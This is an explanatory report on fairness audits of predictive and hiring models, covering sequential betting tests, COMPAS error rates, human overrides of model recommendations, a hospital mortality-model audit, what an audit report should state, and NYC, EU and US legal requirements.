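If an auditor tests a fair model every month on new data at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% over a year (1 − 0.95¹²) and 71% over two years. Repeatedly testing the same growing dataset also produces extra false alarms, though they build up more slowly.

One correction is to halve the significance level with each test, to 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on. The total risk of a false alarm then never exceeds 5%, however many tests there are. But the tenth test has a level of only 0.005%, so detecting a real gap would take far more data.

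#### Betting against the model

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use a test that lets the auditor look at the result after every new case. Imagine a sceptic who starts with one dollar and bets that the model is unfair. To test the FPR, the auditor takes one new person from each group, both with a negative outcome. Ŷ₁ is 1 if the model flagged the person from group 1 and 0 if it didn't, and Ŷ₂ is the same for group 2. The bet multiplies the sceptic's money by

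1 + λ(Ŷ₁ − Ŷ₂),

where λ is the share of her money that she stakes. She has to choose it before she sees the result. With a positive λ, she wins if the model flagged only the person from group 1 and loses if it flagged only the person from group 2. If it treated both the same, she keeps what she had. A negative λ is a bet in the other direction.

If both groups have the same FPR, wins and losses are equally likely, and no betting strategy makes money on average. The chance that the auditor ever turns one dollar into 20 is then at most one in 20, however long she plays. She reports a gap when her money reaches 20 dollars, so the risk of a false alarm is at most 5% for the whole audit.

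At the COMPAS rates of 44.8% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, if the sceptic always stakes 30% of her money on the Black defendant being the only one flagged, she wins 34% of the bets, loses 13% and ties the rest. She reaches 20 dollars after about 70 pairs on average. If the rates were 31% and 25%, even the best fixed stake would need about 670 pairs, since the number needed roughly quadruples when the gap halves.

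With the real method, the auditor doesn't need to know in advance which group is worse off. An algorithm starts the stake, λ, at zero and adjusts it after each result, which makes the method somewhat slower than betting the best stake from the start.

#### Small gaps and changing models

With enough data, the basic test will detect even a trivial gap. An auditor who wants to tolerate gaps of up to ε subtracts ε from the difference in each bet and plays two games, one for each direction of the gap. Because two games give two chances of a false alarm, the auditor reports a gap only when one game reaches 40 times its starting money.

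The tolerance ε is a difference in percentage points, but Aequitas's pass range uses ratios, so the auditor has to convert one to the other. White defendants' FPR is 23.5%, so a disparity of 1.25 is a gap of about 6 points.

The test can also detect a gap that opens later because the model or the population has changed. It will eventually detect the gap if it persists, but may miss one that soon closes.

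Chugg and colleagues tried the betting method on loan, census and insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test without a correction sometimes detected a real gap sooner, but only with a false-alarm rate of around 50% or more. The halving correction was usually slower than betting. In one experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, and betting still kept false alarms within the limit.

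These experiments fed existing datasets to the test one case at a time. In a live system, each outcome may take months or years to arrive, so no test can give an early warning about error rates. The researchers have published their code, which an auditor would run alongside Aequitas.

### Auditing the model and the final decision

When staff can override a model, its recommendations and the final decisions can have different gaps. Suppose a hiring model recommends 40 of 100 applicants in each of two groups. Its selection-rate disparity is 1. A recruiter then turns down 4 of the 40 in group A and 16 of the 40 in group B, and interviews the rest:

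| | Group A | Group B | Disparity, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommends | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1 |
| Recruiter overrides | 4 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 4 |
| Interviewed | 36 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 0.67 |

A hiring process can fail an audit even when its model passes. The reverse can also happen, if staff notice that the model is missing good applicants from one group and bring some of them back. The auditor should therefore run Aequitas twice on the same people, first with the model's recommendation in the `score` column and then with the final decision. They should also count how many people staff rejected after the model recommended them, and how many staff selected when it had not.

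These counts don't show whether the recruiter or the model was right. To determine that, the auditor needs outcomes, but the decision itself may have changed them or prevented anyone from observing them.

Overrides can be frequent. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on smaller applicant pools, in which employers shortlisted 18% to 31% of those ranked in the bottom half. Recruiters probably do this less often for jobs with as many applicants as those in the pymetrics data.

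Employers may also use a different cutoff from the one in the audit. Some pymetrics clients divided recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", and others sorted all applicants into five tiers. If an employer interviewed only the top tier, an audit of the vendor's yes-or-no recommendations would provide little information about who got an interview.

### How much work an audit takes

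In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (2022), Lu, Sattler and colleagues recorded the hours they spent auditing two models at Stanford's hospitals and clinics. Both estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year, so that clinicians can talk with high-risk patients about the care they want. One came from Epic, which makes Stanford's records software, and Stanford built the other. The team audited the Epic model in primary care and both models in inpatient cancer care and general hospital medicine.

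To avoid waiting for deaths, the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within one year (two years for primary care patients). They counted a "no" as a positive outcome.

The audits took 145 person-hours in primary care, 88 in cancer care and 111 in hospital medicine. In primary care, processing and analysing the data took 41 of those hours, and asking doctors for labels and organising chocolates to thank them took 51. Each audit took eight to ten months from start to finish. Lu and colleagues estimate that a repeat would take about 75 hours per setting, because they had already written and revised the code and presentations.

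They wrote their own analysis code and mention no fairness toolkit. Aequitas could have calculated some of the rates, but that would have saved at most part of the 41 hours. Someone would still have had to obtain the data, get permission to link doctors with their patients, and collect the labels.

This fits the earlier examples of toolkit users, who could calculate the rates easily enough but struggled to choose a measure or a threshold.

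#### Problems the team found

The Epic model recognised 28 of the 105 cancer-care cases that doctors had labelled positive. Among Hispanic men whose race was recorded as "Other", it recognised none of 13. The team's bootstrap gave an interval of 0% to 0% for this group, because resampling 13 misses can only produce misses. An exact calculation gives 0% to 25%. The model may well be worse for these men, but the result is much less certain than the bootstrap interval implies. Lu and colleagues recommend exact intervals for small groups in future audits.

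Doctors could see the Stanford model's flag when they labelled patients, and one of the two who labelled the cancer patients sometimes looked at it. This would make the model appear more accurate than it was.

After the audit, the team surveyed the people who would decide whether to use the models. All ten respondents said that subgroup results would affect their decision, and eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits. But the respondents appear to have co-authored the paper, so their views may not be typical.

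### What the report should state

An audit report should give readers enough detail to repeat the calculation and to judge whether the data suit the question. For COMPAS, the main entries would be:

| What to state | COMPAS example |
|---|---|
| Population and period | 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with scores from 2013 and 2014 |
| Score and cutoff | Recidivism score from 1 to 10, with 5 or above counted as a flag |
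| Outcome label | New arrest within two years, which may differ from a new offence |
| Groups and sizes | 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, using the sheriff's office's classifications |
| Deciding rate, reference group and pass range | FPR, white defendants, 0.8 to 1.25 |
| Result | 805 of 1,795 compared with 349 of 1,488, a disparity of 1.91 (95% interval 1.72 to 2.12) |
| Missing or doubtful data | Wrong criminal records for about 4% of a sample; 998 people included only because of a re-arrest |
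| Who selected the data | ProPublica, from public records |

Along with the results, the auditor should publish which rate they chose and when they chose it. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the auditor made that choice before seeing the results. Publishing the counts also lets readers calculate any rate the auditor left out.

An audit report should include how much data is missing and why. When Lu and colleagues matched doctors' labels to predictions and patient records in the two hospital settings, they lost about a quarter of the labels for the Epic model and 44% to 45% for the Stanford model. If the patients whose labels were lost differed from the rest, the audit could have missed or exaggerated a gap between groups.

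The report should include how many clients or sites use the model, how many the audit covered, and who chose them. A vendor that chooses which clients' records the auditor sees can leave out the clients with the worst gaps, and every calculation in the report will still be correct.

For a language model, the report also needs the exact prompt, the settings, the date and the model name returned with each response. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompt only because the 2025 files still existed. The 2025 data lacked the returned model names, so a change in the model remains a possible explanation for the changed results.

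### What the laws ask for

#### New York City

The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the city's Local Law 144 the first of its kind in the United States. Since July 2023, employers that use automated hiring tools have had to commission an independent bias audit, which is valid for up to a year. For a tool that gives a yes or no, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the most-selected group. The comparison covers sex, race and combinations of the two.

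The law doesn't require error rates, so an audit can comply without showing whether the tool overlooks qualified people in one group more often than in another. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

An audit may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide gaps at individual jobs, such as the gaps Bommasani and colleagues found.

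Compliance has been weak, and outsiders struggle to measure it. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers initially decide whether theirs qualify. An employer with no audit on its website may have broken the law, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered.

In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert to clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects "more aggressive and sophisticated" enforcement from the responsible city department, which has gained money and staff. That forecast is about the department's work in general, so enforcement on hiring tools may not increase.

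#### The European Union

The EU AI Act is broader, and hiring tools are among the systems it classes as high-risk. Providers of these systems have to show that a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and then monitor it throughout its life. The Act doesn't prescribe a selection-rate ratio or any other single measure of group fairness, so providers still make the choices in an Aequitas audit.

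Lifetime monitoring suits a changing model better than a yearly certificate, but the provider of a hiring tool may depend on someone else's language model. Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to that model. The hiring company could therefore be responsible for monitoring a change nobody told it about.

The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for hiring and similar uses until December 2027 at the latest. Anyone planning an audit around these duties should check the dates in the current version of the Act.

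#### The United States

Federal pressure to audit has come mainly from the risk of a disparate-impact case, in which a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines is part of the same retreat from enforcement. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) also reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

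Applicants can still bring their own cases under the Civil Rights Act. Mills lists *Mobley v. Workday* as a test of whether a company that sells a hiring tool can face discrimination claims. Employers and vendors may therefore need audit results in court even if no federal agency asks for them.
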